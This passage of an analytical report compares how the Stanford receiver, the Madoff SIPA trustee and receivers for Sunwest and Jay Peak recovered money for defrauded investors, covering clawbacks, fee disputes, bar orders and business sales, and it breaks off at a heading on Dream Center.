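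The liquidators have recovered much less for investors than Janvey has. By May 2025 they had paid creditors 2.6% of their claims, or about $133 million, according to the Stanford International Bank Joint Liquidators' *Twentieth report of the JLs* (2025).

### Seventeen years of recoveries

Investors waited more than four years for a first payment. Insurance Journal (2013) reported in September of that year that Janvey had sent out most of a first allotment, about $1 million. One investor in Antigua called it "the biggest disappointment". The later totals come from letters, statements and reports by Janvey and his lawyers. Insurance Journal's *Court Relieves Insurers of $65 Million Payment Linked to Stanford Ponzi Scheme* (2019) and Insurance Journal (2021) give the figures for 2019 and 2021. An investors' petition, *17 Years, Half Our Savings Lost*, quotes the figures for 2025 and 2026.

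| Date | Recovered so far | Paid to investors |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | $573 million | $232 million authorized |
| September 2021 | More than $1 billion | $443 million by that April |
| August 2025 | $2.82 billion | $1.65 billion |
| March 2026 | No new figure | Final $339 million scheduled |

The last two payments add up to about $1.99 billion, or 40% of the $5 billion lost. The *Joint Reply Brief of Appellants* (2026), from Janvey's law firm, Baker Botts, puts the amount payable to investors at more than $2.1 billion, which would be about 42%. According to the petition, professional fees, including those of the investors' committee, were $506.5 million, and other administrative expenses were $68.4 million. Together they were about 20% of the recoveries. The petition's figures leave roughly $250 million of the recoveries unexplained.

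A 40% recovery is good for a fraud of this size. Baker Botts cites a Minnesota judge who in 2021 ranked a recovery of just over 30% among the very best in large fraud cases. But the final payment came about 17 years after the bank failed.

Most of the improvement after 2021 came from five banks that Janvey and the committee had accused of helping Stanford. Toronto-Dominion agreed to pay $1.205 billion, Société Générale $157 million, Trustmark and Independent Bank $100 million each, and HSBC $40 million, according to the Stanford Financial Group Examiner (2026), whom Godbey appointed to look after investors' interests. These settlements total about $1.6 billion, or 57% of everything recovered.

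The money was still slow to arrive. Stanford, in prison, appealed against the settlements, mostly to dispute his conviction, and Godbey found that his appeals against two of them were not in good faith. None of the five banks had paid anything by December 2023. The first payments funded by the Toronto-Dominion, HSBC and Independent settlements were scheduled in November 2024, about twenty months after those deals were announced.

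Stanford's estate started with little cash and billions of dollars in debts, and the takeover itself could not change that. How much investors got back depended on whether rich outsiders had dealt with Stanford and whether the receiver could afford to sue them for more than a decade.

### Clawback suits

A clawback is a suit to recover money that a failed firm paid out before its collapse. Janvey based his clawbacks mostly on a Texas law that lets creditors recover transfers made to cheat them.

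The receiver first tried to recover money from ordinary investors who had cashed in their CDs before the collapse. He did not try to prove a fraudulent transfer, arguing instead that the investors were merely holding someone else's money. The Fifth Circuit rejected this in November 2009 because the investors' contracts with the bank entitled them to the payments. In 2014 it let him use Texas fraudulent-transfer law to recover the interest they had received, while they kept their original deposits. That is a reasonable compromise, since the interest had come from other victims' deposits.

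He also recovered political donations from five Democratic and Republican party committees, to which Stanford's companies had given about $1.6 million. The committees argued, among other things, that federal campaign-finance law overrode the Texas statute. They lost, as Legal Newsline's *Fifth Circuit orders return of political contributions made by Allen Stanford* reports.

The biggest dispute was a $79 million suit against Gary Magness, a Denver billionaire who had invested in the CDs. Magness had reason to suspect fraud before he withdrew his money, but he said an investigation would have been futile because Stanford had hidden the fraud so well. The Fifth Circuit didn't accept this as good faith. According to The Texas Lawbook, Chief Judge Carl Stewart wrote, "Failing to inquire when on inquiry notice does not indicate good faith." The court later refused Magness another jury trial on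 the issue. He was also a creditor of the estate, and in 2025 Godbey declined to rank his claims below those of all other creditors.

### The argument over fees

The SEC and the examiner objected to Janvey's bills within months of his appointment. The receivership spent $52.1 million on professional fees and $50.3 million on other expenses before investors received anything, according to Financial Advisor's *Allen Stanford Victims May Get Some Money Back Finally*. A lawyer for more than 480 investors said Janvey could have paid investors a year or more earlier.

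Godbey approved the bills but held back part of each one until he could see the results. He started at 20%, went as high as 35%, and settled on 10% from 2012. By October 2024 the amount withheld had reached $29.5 million. Janvey asked for $43 million, which included all of the withheld money, an increase for the delay, and payment for preparing fee applications. In October 2025 Godbey awarded $14.9 million.

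Janvey and several of the firms appealed, and the parties finished their written arguments in June 2026. Baker Botts says that 44 firms worked more than 540,000 hours at discounted rates, and that Godbey approved the hours and rates more than eighty times. It also objects that he cut every firm's withheld pay by half without identifying any deficient work. The SEC concedes that the results were "commendable", but replies that investors waited fifteen years for any significant recovery while the professionals collected about 80% of their bills.

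Baker Botts has a point about the uniform cut, which fell equally on lawyers who won settlements and accountants who traced deposits. Godbey's decision to make a cut is still understandable. He had withheld the money because nobody could judge the results in 2009, and a result that takes this long is worth less to the people waiting for it.

The sum disputed in the fee appeal is small next to the contingency fees. The lawyers who sued Toronto-Dominion were entitled by contract to about $300 million of that settlement. They accepted $100 million at the request of Janvey and the examiner, which saved investors about $200 million, several times the disputed sum.

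### Why settling defendants want bar orders

A bank or insurance broker that pays a receiver gains little if thousands of investors can still sue it over the same fraud. The defendants who settled with Janvey therefore insisted on bar orders, which block such suits. This is a problem because a receiver owns only the claims of the companies he controls. He cannot bring the separate claim of an investor whom a broker personally misled.

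The leading case is *Zacarias*. Janvey and the investors' committee sued two insurance brokers, Willis and Bowen, Miclette & Britt, for helping Stanford advertise his supposed insurance. Stanford employees drafted letters praising the bank, the brokers put them on their own letterhead, and Stanford's advisers sent them to customers. Willis agreed to pay $120 million and Bowen $12.85 million, on condition that Godbey bar all other Stanford-related suits against them. The 509 objectors were seeking more than $350 million in total through their own suits. At least 477 of them were also due a share of the receivership's money.

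The Fifth Circuit upheld the bar orders 2–1 in December 2019. Judge Patrick Higginbotham wrote that investors in a failed fraud have an incentive to race each other to court, which wastes money and leaves slower investors with nothing. A receivership prevents this by collecting all the assets and dividing them proportionally. He saw the objectors' claims as derivative of Janvey's because both concerned losses from the same scheme. He also reasoned that every dollar the objectors won from the brokers was one Janvey could not collect.

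Judge Don Willett dissented. He wrote that the brokers had harmed Stanford's companies by failing to stop the fraud, and had separately harmed the investors by sending them misleading letters. In his view, the fraud claims therefore belonged to the investors, and the court had no power to end them.

Willett has the better legal argument. Higginbotham treated the $132 million as property already in the court's custody, but the brokers would owe it only if the bar orders took effect, so the orders helped create the property used to justify them. Higginbotham's point about competing for dollars is also weaker for Willis, which could probably have paid both sides, than for Bowen, which was relying on a shrinking insurance policy. But the majority has a strong practical case. Without the orders there would probably have been no settlement, and most of the 18,000 investors had no lawsuit of their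 own against the brokers.

The Fifth Circuit had set some limits six months earlier, when it overturned a $65 million settlement with Lloyd's of London and other insurers. The bar orders in that deal stopped former Stanford employees from claiming under policies that also covered them, and gave them nothing in return. The orders also ended the employees' complaints, unrelated to the fraud, about how the insurers had handled their claims. Judge Edith Jones wrote that a court could not take away such rights "for the sake of the greater good". Janvey received the $65 million in 2021, after Godbey approved the settlement again.

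### *Purdue Pharma* and the *Ovation* petition

In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a bankruptcy plan for the maker of the opioid OxyContin. The Sackler family, who owned the company but had not filed for bankruptcy themselves, had offered up to $6 billion in exchange for an end to opioid lawsuits against them. The justices held 5–4 that the Bankruptcy Code does not let a court end claims against someone who isn't bankrupt without the claimants' consent.

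Opponents of bar orders say the same rule should apply to receiverships, because it would be odd if a judge relying on general equitable powers could do what a judge with a detailed statute could not.

Chicago Title's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) replies that *Purdue* depended on the wording of bankruptcy statutes that don't apply to receiverships. This is true, but it doesn't explain why a receivership judge, who has fewer written powers than a bankruptcy judge, should be able to do more. The *Purdue* majority offers a better reply by distinguishing the victims' own claims from derivative ones, which belong to the bankrupt company and which the company can settle. The two decisions are compatible if the investors' claims in *Zacarias* were derivative, but if Willett was right that they weren't, *Purdue* makes *Zacarias* much harder to defend.

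The Supreme Court had a chance to resolve this in *Ovation Fund Management II v. Nossaman*. The case came from a California Ponzi scheme in which Gina Champion-Cain raised money for nonexistent loans to liquor-license applicants. Ovation, an investment adviser, had put more than $50 million of its clients' money into the scheme. Chicago Title, which had held the escrow accounts, settled with Ovation for $47 million, which covered all of Ovation's investors' losses, its legal fees and $10 million of its management fees. Ovation then sued Nossaman, a law firm, for more. Nossaman had agreed to pay Chicago Title $4.75 million in a deal that depended on a bar order, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the order that ended Ovation's suit.

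Ovation asked the Supreme Court whether a receivership court can extinguish claims between two outsiders to the receivership without the claimant's consent. The SEC took no position on whether the Court should hear the case, according to Mealey's *SEC Takes No Position On Investment Fund's High Court Petition* (2025). The Court asked the other side for a response but denied the petition on January 12, 2026, according to the docket in SCOTUSblog's *Ovation Fund Management II, LLC v. Nossaman LLP*. It had also declined to review *Zacarias* in 2020.

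*Ovation* was a poor case for testing the power. Chicago Title pointed out that Ovation had accepted in the lower courts that judges can issue such orders, and had promised to support the one protecting Chicago Title. The investors in the case had also recovered everything they lost, and the justices in *Purdue* had expressly declined to decide what happens when a plan pays claims in full.

The appeals courts differ in how they describe a receivership court's power to bar claims. Ovation relied on a 2023 Sixth Circuit decision, *Digital Media Solutions v. South University of Ohio*, which refused to let a receivership court bar claims that were independent of the receiver's. Chicago Title answered that every circuit makes that distinction and that only the facts differ. A stronger challenge would come from investors who have recovered little, have objected from the start, and can show that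 the settling defendant lied to them directly.

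## The Madoff trustee and what a special statute adds

Irving Picard has recovered more than $15 billion for customers of Bernard Madoff's brokerage, over five times what Ralph Janvey recovered for Stanford's investors. Both men spent about seventeen years unwinding a Ponzi scheme, but Picard is a trustee under the Securities Investor Protection Act of 1970 (SIPA), not an equity receiver. Congress wrote SIPA for failed brokerages and decided in advance most of what a judge in a receivership has to work out case by case, including who pays for the work.

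### How a SIPA liquidation works

When a brokerage failed before 1970, its customers often found that their cash and securities were gone or stuck in a long bankruptcy, as Judge Srinivasan (2014) recounted in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Securities Investor Protection Corporation*. The Securities Investor Protection Act (SIPA) created the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) to protect them. Under the U.S. Code (2020), SIPC is a nonprofit corporation, not a government agency, although the president, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve choose its seven directors. Most registered brokerages must join and pay into its fund, usually in proportion to their revenue. If the fund runs short, the SEC can lend SIPC up to $2.5 billion borrowed from the Treasury.

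The SEC and the industry's self-regulatory bodies must notify SIPC immediately when they learn that a brokerage is in or near financial difficulty. If SIPC decides that the firm has failed its customers or may be about to, it can ask a federal court for a protective decree, a ruling that places the customers under the Act's protection. The judge must grant the decree if the brokerage consents or doesn't contest it. Otherwise, under the U.S. Code, the judge has to find at least one of these conditions:

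- the firm is insolvent or can't pay its debts as they fall due;
- it is already in a proceeding with a receiver, trustee or liquidator;
- it is breaking the rules on financial responsibility or on pledging customers' securities;
- it can't do the calculations that would show whether it is complying with those rules.

None of these conditions requires proof of fraud. If the firm doesn't consent, the judge normally hears the application three business days after SIPC files it.

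The judge must then appoint whoever SIPC names, "in its sole discretion", as trustee and as the trustee's lawyer. The main limit is that neither may have a disqualifying tie to the firm, and customers and creditors can object to such a tie at a later hearing. The case moves to the bankruptcy court, where the trustee can use the Bankruptcy Code's powers to take back payments. The court's jurisdiction covers the firm's property wherever it is, so the trustee, unlike a receiver, doesn't have to file papers in other districts within ten days.

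SIPA also takes priority over equity receivership. Once SIPC files its application, the court must halt any existing receivership over the brokerage, though it can appoint a temporary receiver until the trustee takes over. Since 2010, a SIPC member with customers has needed SIPC's consent to enter any receivership, except under a separate law for very large financial firms.

The trustee collects a fund of "customer property" and divides it among customers in proportion to their net equity, which is roughly what the firm owed each customer. If a customer's share doesn't cover the claim, SIPC adds up to $500,000 for securities. The trustee's fees come out of the firm's other assets, known as the general estate, and SIPC pays any fees those assets don't cover.

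### Four days in December 2008

FBI agents arrested Madoff on Thursday, December 11, 2008, and the SEC sued him and his firm the same day. At 6:42 that evening, Judge Louis Stanton of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York appointed a New York lawyer, Lee Richards, as receiver over the firm's assets, according to the docket in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Madoff et al* (2008). On Friday Stanton froze the defendants' assets, extended the receivership to Madoff's British companies, and barred outsiders from putting the defendants into bankruptcy without his approval.

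SIPC was already looking for a trustee. It telephoned Picard on the day the news broke, according to *A Message from SIPA Trustee Irving H. Picard*. On Monday, December 15, SIPC applied for a protective decree, the firm consented, and Stanton granted it. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Order* let Picard take possession of the firm's property and records immediately. His law firm, BakerHostetler, became his counsel. Stanton also halted any equity receivership over the brokerage, ending Richards's four days in charge there. Richards stayed on as receiver for two British companies, which SIPA didn't cover, according to an SEC release.

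The brief receivership's one lasting effect was that the trustee values customers' claims as of December 11 instead of December 15. SIPA treats the earlier date as the filing date because the SEC's lawsuit had led to the appointment of a receiver.

The handover was quick because SIPC could choose a trustee without persuading a judge that he was the best candidate, and because nobody opposed the application. A brokerage that insisted it was solvent could have forced a hearing, but it would have had much less to argue about than Timothy Barton did, because SIPC would not have had to show that a monitor or an asset freeze was inadequate.

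### The part of the firm that was real

Madoff's brokerage had two lawful units. One was a market maker, which stood ready to buy and sell particular shares and earned money on the difference between the two prices. The other traded with the firm's own money. Both dealt with real counterparties on live trading systems, while the fraudulent advisory business worked from a separate floor with one outdated computer that could not execute trades. Judge Burton Lifland of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York describes this arrangement in *Securities Investor Protection Corporation v. Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities LLC*, adding that the lawful units were unprofitable and that money from the fraud had kept them going since at least 2007.

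One of the purposes SIPA lists for a liquidation is "to sell or transfer offices and other productive units" of the business (as reproduced by Counsel Stack). Picard sold the market-making business, but it had stopped operating on December 12, the day of the freeze and three days before his appointment. On March 27, 2009, he announced a provisional buyer and dismissed the few remaining staff (Picard (2009), in *Madoff Trustee to Sell Market Making Business for Up to $15.5 Million*). The buyer, the Boston brokerage Castor Pollux, was getting computer systems and intellectual property and would need a lot of capital to restart trading.

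Competition improved the price. After an April auction with three bidders, Castor Pollux agreed to pay $1 million at closing and up to $24.5 million more through 2013, according to Picard (2009), in *Press Release Of Irving H. Picard*. The Jerusalem Post's *Trustee agrees to sell part of Madoff's business to reimburse victims* reported that Madoff had recently valued the business at $700 million. The buyer closed the deal and renamed itself Surge Trading, according to NH Business Review's *Picking up the pieces*.

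Madoff's figure was surely inflated, and a unit that depended on stolen money might have failed anyway. But the statute's instruction to sell productive units was of little use once the unit had been closed for three months.

### Net equity

Customers' last statements, dated November 30, 2008, showed that the firm owed them about $64.8 billion. Madoff's staff had invented nearly all the trades on those statements. They put customers' money in a bank account and made up purchases afterward, using past prices that produced the returns Madoff wanted.

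SIPA defines net equity as what the firm would have owed a customer if it had sold all the customer's "securities positions" on the filing date, minus anything the customer owed the firm. Many customers said this meant the balance on their last statement. Picard counted only the cash each customer had deposited minus the cash withdrawn. Goodwin's *Second Circuit Decision Establishes Framework for Valuing Madoff Investor Claims* (2011) calls these the Last Statement Method and the Net Investment Method.

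Suppose the firm had only two customers, Ann and Bob, and the trustee has collected $6 million for them:

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Deposited | $10 million | $10 million |
| Withdrew | $2 million | $13 million |
| Balance on last statement | $24 million | $16 million |
| Claim, last statement | $24 million | $16 million |
| Share of the $6 million | $3.6 million | $2.4 million |
| Claim, net investment | $8 million | None |
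| Share of the $6 million | $6 million | $0 |

Bob has taken out $3 million more than he put in, and that money came from Ann. Under the last-statement rule, he would receive another $2.4 million while Ann still had not recovered all of her deposits. Under Picard's rule, Ann gets the whole fund, and Picard can sue Bob for some or all of the $3 million, depending on time limits and Bob's defenses.

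Lifland approved Picard's method in 2010, although he conceded that the answer was "not plainly ascertainable in law" and that both sides had compelling arguments. The customers could point to the words "securities positions", since their statements listed such positions, and some had paid income tax on the imaginary profits. The Second Circuit affirmed on August 16, 2011. According to *Trustee's Thirty-Fifth Interim Report* (Picard, 2026), the court reasoned that using the statements would treat invented profits as real and make each customer's recovery depend on Madoff's whims.

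That reasoning is convincing for Madoff's customers, because the only true entries in their accounts were deposits and withdrawals. The Second Circuit did not make it a rule for every case, and according to Simpson Thacher (2011), the judges expected different facts to call for different methods. For example, if a broker pocketed money meant for a real stock, the customer's statement would at least follow the stock's market price.

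SIPC had a financial reason to support Picard. Its advances go to customers whose net equity exceeds their share of the fund, so in the example it would owe $500,000 to Ann under Picard's method but $500,000 each to Ann and Bob under the other. That incentive doesn't make the method wrong, and the SEC supported it too. But a customer could reasonably be uneasy that the organization that chose the trustee also saved money when he read the claims narrowly.

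The SEC wanted to adjust deposits for inflation, but the Second Circuit held in 2015 that SIPA allows neither an inflation adjustment nor interest. A customer who deposited $100,000 decades before the collapse therefore has the same claim as one who deposited $100,000 in 2008.

### Recoveries and costs

By March 31, 2026, Picard had recovered about $15.378 billion and allowed claims of $20.315 billion. BakerHostetler's *17 Years of Groundbreaking Work* puts recoveries at more than $15.485 billion as of August, or about 76% of those claims. Fortune (2018) reports that most of the cash came from lawsuits against customers who had withdrawn more than they deposited. The estate of one such customer, Jeffry Picower, agreed in 2010 to give up $7.2 billion, which Picard and federal prosecutors split.

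Customers have received about $15.38 billion, including about $851 million from SIPC. The most recent distribution, Picard's seventeenth, began on February 27, 2026, and paid out more than $253 million (SIPC 2026). Distributions have reached 72.848% of each allowed claim. Together with SIPC's advances, they have fully repaid 1,547 accounts, including every account with a claim of up to about $1.82 million. Another 744 customers are still owed money.

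The liquidation had cost $2.81 billion to administer by the end of March, and SIPC paid all of it. On August 10, 2026, the bankruptcy judge awarded BakerHostetler another $33.1 million in interim fees, according to the Madoff Trustee's published docket.

| | Madoff (SIPA trustee) | Stanford (equity receiver) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered | $15.378 billion | $2.82 billion |
| Share of claims or losses repaid | 72.8%, plus SIPC advances | About 40% |
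| Costs as a share of recoveries | About 18% | About 20% |
| Who bore the costs | SIPC, funded by brokerages | The investors |

The Madoff figures are as of March 2026. The Stanford recoveries and costs come from an investors' petition. The shares repaid aren't strictly comparable, because one is a percentage of allowed claims and the other is a percentage of estimated losses.

The statute made SIPC, rather than the customers, pay for the trustee's work. It did not lower the cost, since the two cases cost almost the same relative to what they brought in. If Picard's costs had come out of his recoveries, the money left for customers as of March would have been about 62% of their claims instead of 76%. Leaving aside the advances, that difference of 14 percentage points is a reasonable estimate of what SIPC's funding was worth to them.

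It is also probably an underestimate, because a trustee without outside money might have sued fewer people. According to Fortune, Picard has said that the recovery would have stalled years earlier without SIPC. SIPC pays him, so he has an interest in praising it, but Stanford's receiver had to rely partly on lawyers who worked for a share of what they recovered.

The rest of the gap between the two cases has less to do with the statute. Some of Madoff's customers had withdrawn billions of dollars in profits and could still repay them, while Janvey had to get most of his money from outside banks.

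SIPA made a clearer difference to speed. By February 26, 2010, less than fifteen months after Madoff's arrest, SIPC had committed almost $650 million to customers. Stanford's investors waited more than four years for a first payment of any size.

In return, the judge has less control over fees. If SIPC is paying with no reasonable expectation of getting the money back, and it recommends the amount the trustee asked for, the judge has to award that amount. Judge Godbey could not have withheld part of Janvey's pay under such a rule. Customers don't pay the fees, so they have little reason to object. Brokerages pay them but have only three seats on SIPC's board, and the president fills those seats.

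Creditors other than customers, including suppliers, tax authorities and employees, filed general claims for about $1.7 billion, and Picard reports that he has no funds to pay them. Congress had already put customers ahead of them for customer property. In a receivership, they could have asked the judge for a plan that treated them equally with the investors.

### Who counts as a customer

SIPA protects only customers of brokerages that belong to SIPC. Madoff's firm belonged because it had registered as a brokerage in 1960. If he had run the same fraud through a company that was only an investment adviser, SIPC would have had no authority to intervene.

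Many victims had invested through feeder funds, which pooled clients' money and gave it to Madoff. Picard rejected their claims because the funds, not the clients, held the accounts, and the Second Circuit agreed in 2013. These investors could seek payment from a separate Justice Department fund, which paid over $4.3 billion in forfeited money to 40,930 victims, according to Sherwood News.

Stanford's investors tested the definition of a customer more directly. Stanford's Houston brokerage was a member of SIPC, but the Antiguan bank that issued the CDs was not. In August 2009, Janvey asked SIPC to liquidate the brokerage so that people who had bought CDs on its advice could claim. SIPC declined because the brokerage had never held their cash or their certificates. Two years later, the SEC formally concluded that those investors were customers. When SIPC still refused, the SEC asked a court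 to compel SIPC to act, which the SEC had never done before.

The SEC lost in 2012 and again in July 2014, when Judge Srinivasan wrote for the D.C. Circuit. He explained that SIPA protects customers against a broker that loses or takes what it holds for them, but not against bad investments, even ones the broker lied to sell. If a broker tricks a customer into buying a stock and then fails, SIPC has to return only the stock.

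The SEC had also agreed to facts that made its case difficult. Buyers had sent their money to the bank, and most had received their certificates or had someone they chose hold them. The SEC made three main arguments to get around this:

| SEC's argument | Srinivasan's answer |
|---|---|
| The bank and the brokerage were really one fraudulent business, so money paid to the bank was paid to the brokerage. | Then the buyers had lent money to the combined business. SIPA excludes lenders, because their money becomes part of the firm's capital. |
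| Other courts had protected investors who reasonably thought they were paying their broker. | Those investors wanted the broker to buy someone else's securities. CD buyers meant to lend to Stanford. |
| The CDs were only stakes in a Ponzi scheme, so the money was never capital. | The SEC gave no reason why fraud would change the nature of a loan, and the Second Circuit had already denied protection to buyers of fraudulent notes. |

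The first answer is the strongest because it leads to the same result even if one accepts the SEC's account of Stanford's companies. Srinivasan therefore did not have to decide whether to ignore the companies' legal separation.

The decision follows the statute closely, but the distinction it makes must seem arbitrary to the victims. Madoff's customers had a claim because he never bought the securities they had paid for, while Stanford's had none because they received the CDs they had ordered, even though the CDs were worthless. Some Stanford customers also reported that the brokerage's staff had told them SIPC covered the CDs, which contradicted the written disclosures.

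Dombalagian (2021), a law professor, writes that whether the ruling helped or hurt investor protection depends on one's perspective, and that the victims' resentment is understandable. The brokerage industry's trade association, whose members pay for the fund, supported SIPC. A win for the SEC could have required those members to cover losses on investments that a member had merely recommended.

### What Congress settled in advance

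| | Brokerage under SIPA | Company in an SEC receivership |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Danger to customers, with the firm's consent or one of the listed conditions | An alleged securities violation, and whatever showing that circuit requires |
| Designated body | SIPC applies and names the trustee | The SEC applies and usually suggests a receiver, but the judge chooses |
| Funding | The general estate, then SIPC | The company's own assets |
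| Purpose | Return customers' property, sell usable parts of the business, close the rest | Whatever the appointment order provides |

A judge and an agency can reproduce some of what the special statute provides. The judge's appointment order can state a purpose and set an order of payment, and the agency can keep a list of qualified candidates so that one is ready on the day it sues. But neither can make a whole industry pay for the receiver's work, and Congress has passed no law that does this for AI developers. A receiver over one would therefore have to rely on the company's own money, loans against its assets, or someone willing to pay.

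SIPA's purpose also limits the trustee, who works to return property to customers and wind up the firm. The statute does not direct him to keep a business open because the public depends on it. Railroad receivers had that job, and some modern receivers have taken it on too.

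## Whether a receiver can keep a working business running

Most companies in SEC receiverships have little business left to run once new investors stop paying in. The receiver goes through the bank records, sells some real estate and files lawsuits. Barton's receiver had more to manage than most, including a hotel and apartment buildings. The useful evidence on whether a receiver can keep a business running comes from a few cases in which the business had many customers and employees.

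On the hopeful view, a receivership replaces dishonest managers with a neutral one. The litigation stay holds off lenders and the company stops paying investors returns it never earned, which gives the new manager time to find a buyer who will pay more for a working business than for its parts. Railroad receivers worked this way for years.

Doubters reply that a business can collapse before the receiver understands its accounts. Customers go elsewhere, and the court can't order them to come back, though it can forbid lenders to foreclose. Suppliers want cash in advance, good employees take other jobs, and regulators reconsider the company's licenses.

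### Sunwest's homes for the elderly

In early 2008, Sunwest Management of Salem, Oregon, had 290 homes for the elderly, more than 18,000 residents and $2.7 billion of debt. These figures come from Allen Matkins' *David Osias and David Zaro Receive Turnaround Management Association's Highest Honor* (2011), a press release by the receiver's lawyers.

Sunwest's founder, Jon Harder, bought homes with mortgages and investors' money. Each investor received part ownership of a particular building, and Sunwest typically promised "rent" of 10% a year. It raised about $430 million this way between 2001 and June 2008, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon's *Findings of Fact in Support of Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2010).

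Sunwest moved cash to whichever home needed it and kept paying rent to the owners of homes that were losing money, although investors thought they were taking a risk on one building. In the first nine months of 2008, 58% of the homes had negative cash flow. At a meeting on May 30 of that year, Sunwest's largest lender, GE, told Harder that it intended to foreclose on at least part of its $590 million of loans. Ten days later, Sunwest finished raising about $5 million for another home from investors it had not told about the meeting.

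Harder pleaded guilty in 2015 to wire fraud and money laundering and received a 15-year sentence, which President Trump commuted in 2021. A court later ordered him to repay $74 million, according to the IRS's *Former CEO of Sunwest Management ordered to pay over $74 million* (2023).

By January 2009, more than 100 of the properties were at risk of foreclosure. A home for the elderly can't close for a few weeks while a receiver reviews the finances, because residents live there and depend on the staff for care.

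The accounts of one home, Victory Hills in Kansas City, help explain why a rescue was possible. Victory Hills lost more than $430,000 in 2007, but its revenue covered its operating expenses. The losses came from debt payments and rent owed to investors, which a court can suspend. A home in that position can keep operating on residents' fees for as long as the court stops creditors from collecting.

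### Who ran Sunwest and who paid

The SEC sued on March 2, 2009, and asked for a receiver the same day. Judge Michael Hogan refused most of the request, then had the two sides and the proposed receiver negotiate. Sunwest already had a chief restructuring officer, Clyde Hamstreet, a turnaround specialist it had hired in November 2008, and 25 of its companies were in bankruptcy. The U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction and Appointing Receiver* (2009), signed on March 10, divided the work:

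| Job | Who had it |
|---|---|
| Investigating, following investors' money and suing outsiders | The receiver, Michael Grassmueck |
| Running the homes, controlling the cash and selling property | Hamstreet |
| Directing Hamstreet | A management committee, eventually two investors and two unsecured creditors |
| Companies already in bankruptcy | The bankruptcy court |
| Protecting residents' health and welfare | State and local regulators, who kept all their powers |

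The receiver in this much-praised case did not run the business. The SEC had even named Hamstreet in its lawsuit as a relief defendant, a person who may hold money from the alleged wrongdoing but isn't accused of it. Hogan told Grassmueck to review Hamstreet's dealings with Sunwest but left Hamstreet in charge of the homes in the meantime.

Some of the money for the rescue came from an earlier property deal, the Lone Star sale. The order let Grassmueck draw an advance of up to $2 million from the proceeds for his and his advisers' costs, to be repaid from whatever he won in lawsuits. Harder's share of the proceeds would go to Hamstreet if the bankruptcy court approved. Two other owners received protection from creditors' lawsuits on condition that they turn over what the Sunwest companies had paid them since November 20, 2008. The order also barred creditors from ending Sunwest's contracts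 to manage the homes.

Hogan approved a plan for the whole group in October 2009. It treated several hundred companies as one enterprise because Grassmueck had found the money so mixed that tracing it was virtually impossible. Investors in profitable homes would therefore share with investors in failing ones. Some lenders objected that Sunwest had recorded every transfer, but Hogan found the evidence against them overwhelming and authorized a single bankruptcy reorganization for the group.

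Individual lenders made their own deals. A Detroit pension fund that had lent against three homes agreed to take over one of them, Crystal Terrace, and change the terms of its loans on the other two. The fund's lawyers, Shumener and Oh (2009), explained in *Further Case Management Statement of Plaintiff* that the handover had to wait until the new operator got its own Oregon license, which they expected to take two to three months.

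### What Sunwest's investors recovered

A joint venture led by the investment firm Blackstone and the senior-housing company Emeritus began negotiating in August 2009 and won a bankruptcy auction in May 2010. It took control of 132 homes on August 5, 2010, seventeen months after Grassmueck's appointment, and 12 more by December. Business Wire's *Sunwest Receivership Makes First Distribution to Claimants* (2010), a press release from Hamstreet's firm, values the deal at $1.2 billion in cash, securities and debt the buyers took on. Allen Matkins puts it at $1.35 billion.

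Investors and unsecured creditors received their first payment, worth $228 million or 40% of their claims, in December 2010. Some took part of it as securities in a company that owned 13% of the joint venture. Grassmueck and Hamstreet expected to pay another 18 to 20 cents on the dollar over the next two to three years. Secured lenders recovered everything, according to Allen Matkins.

This is a good result for a company that had stopped paying most of its investors in the summer of 2008. Hamstreet's lawyer said that without the receivership most of them "would have been lucky to recover ten cents on the dollar", though he was praising his own team's work. The receivership brought hundreds of companies before one judge and stopped creditors from pursuing them one at a time, but bankruptcy deserves a good part of the credit because the sale went through there.

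An appeals court also sent the appointment back to Hogan for proper findings. He made them in April 2010, thirteen months after appointing Grassmueck and a month after approving the purchase agreement. By then, returning the business to its owners would have been very hard.

### Jay Peak

Jay Peak is a ski resort in northern Vermont. Its owner, Ariel Quiros, and its president, Bill Stenger, raised money for hotels and other projects through EB-5, a federal program that offers green cards to foreigners whose investments create jobs in the United States. Most investors put in $500,000 each. In April 2016 the SEC accused the two men of misusing more than $200 million of the $350 million they had raised, and of covering shortfalls in earlier projects with money from later ones.

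The receiver, a Florida lawyer named Michael Goldberg, had to keep ski lifts, hotels and an indoor water park open. Closing them would have hurt both the investors' finances and their chances of getting green cards, because a green card under EB-5 depends on the jobs the project creates.

Goldberg left the daily work to people who knew the resort. When it was sold, he credited "general manager Steve Wright and his team", according to SAM Magazine's *PGRI Closes on Jay Peak Acquisition* (2022).

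Suppliers had less reason to stop doing business with Jay Peak after the brokerage Raymond James, which had held accounts for the investment projects, agreed to a $150 million settlement about a year into the receivership. The settlement repaid in full about $5.8 million owed to 42 contractors and another $5.1 million owed to about 513 businesses, nonprofits and towns, according to the Vermont governor's office in *$150 million settlement reached to reimburse Jay Peak and Burke Mountain creditors*.

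Customers also helped finance the resort by buying season passes and paying for lodging in advance. The amounts Goldberg still owed them at the end came off the sale proceeds, along with bond debt.

By 2019, possible buyers, including Pacific Group Resorts, were looking at Jay Peak (SnowBrains' *Pacific Group Resorts, Inc. Has Bought Jay Peak Resort, VT, for $76-Million* quotes the minutes of a meeting that year). Then the pandemic closed the Canadian border. In August 2022, Goldberg asked the judge to approve a sale to Pacific Group for $58 million unless someone offered more. Two other bidders joined an auction in September, and after about 48 rounds Pacific Group won with a bid of $76 million, 31% above its first offer.

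Vermont Business Magazine's *Pacific Group Resorts completes purchase of Jay Peak Resort* (2022) reported that the sale closed on November 1, 2022, once Vermont had agreed to transfer the leases on the ski terrain. The receivership had begun six and a half years earlier. The sale netted a little over $67 million, of which $60 million was for 529 investors. Each was due about $113,421, just under 23% of a $500,000 investment, according to *Defrauded Jay Peak investors in line for payments*.

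That was well below the "back-of-a-napkin estimate" of around 40 cents on the dollar that Goldberg had given the judge in September (Valley News' *As judge OKs $76 million sale of Jay Peak Resort, receiver says* (2022)). The receivership kept the resort open, but the sale could return only part of the investors' money because much of it had never gone into the resort.

### Dream Center and Argosy University

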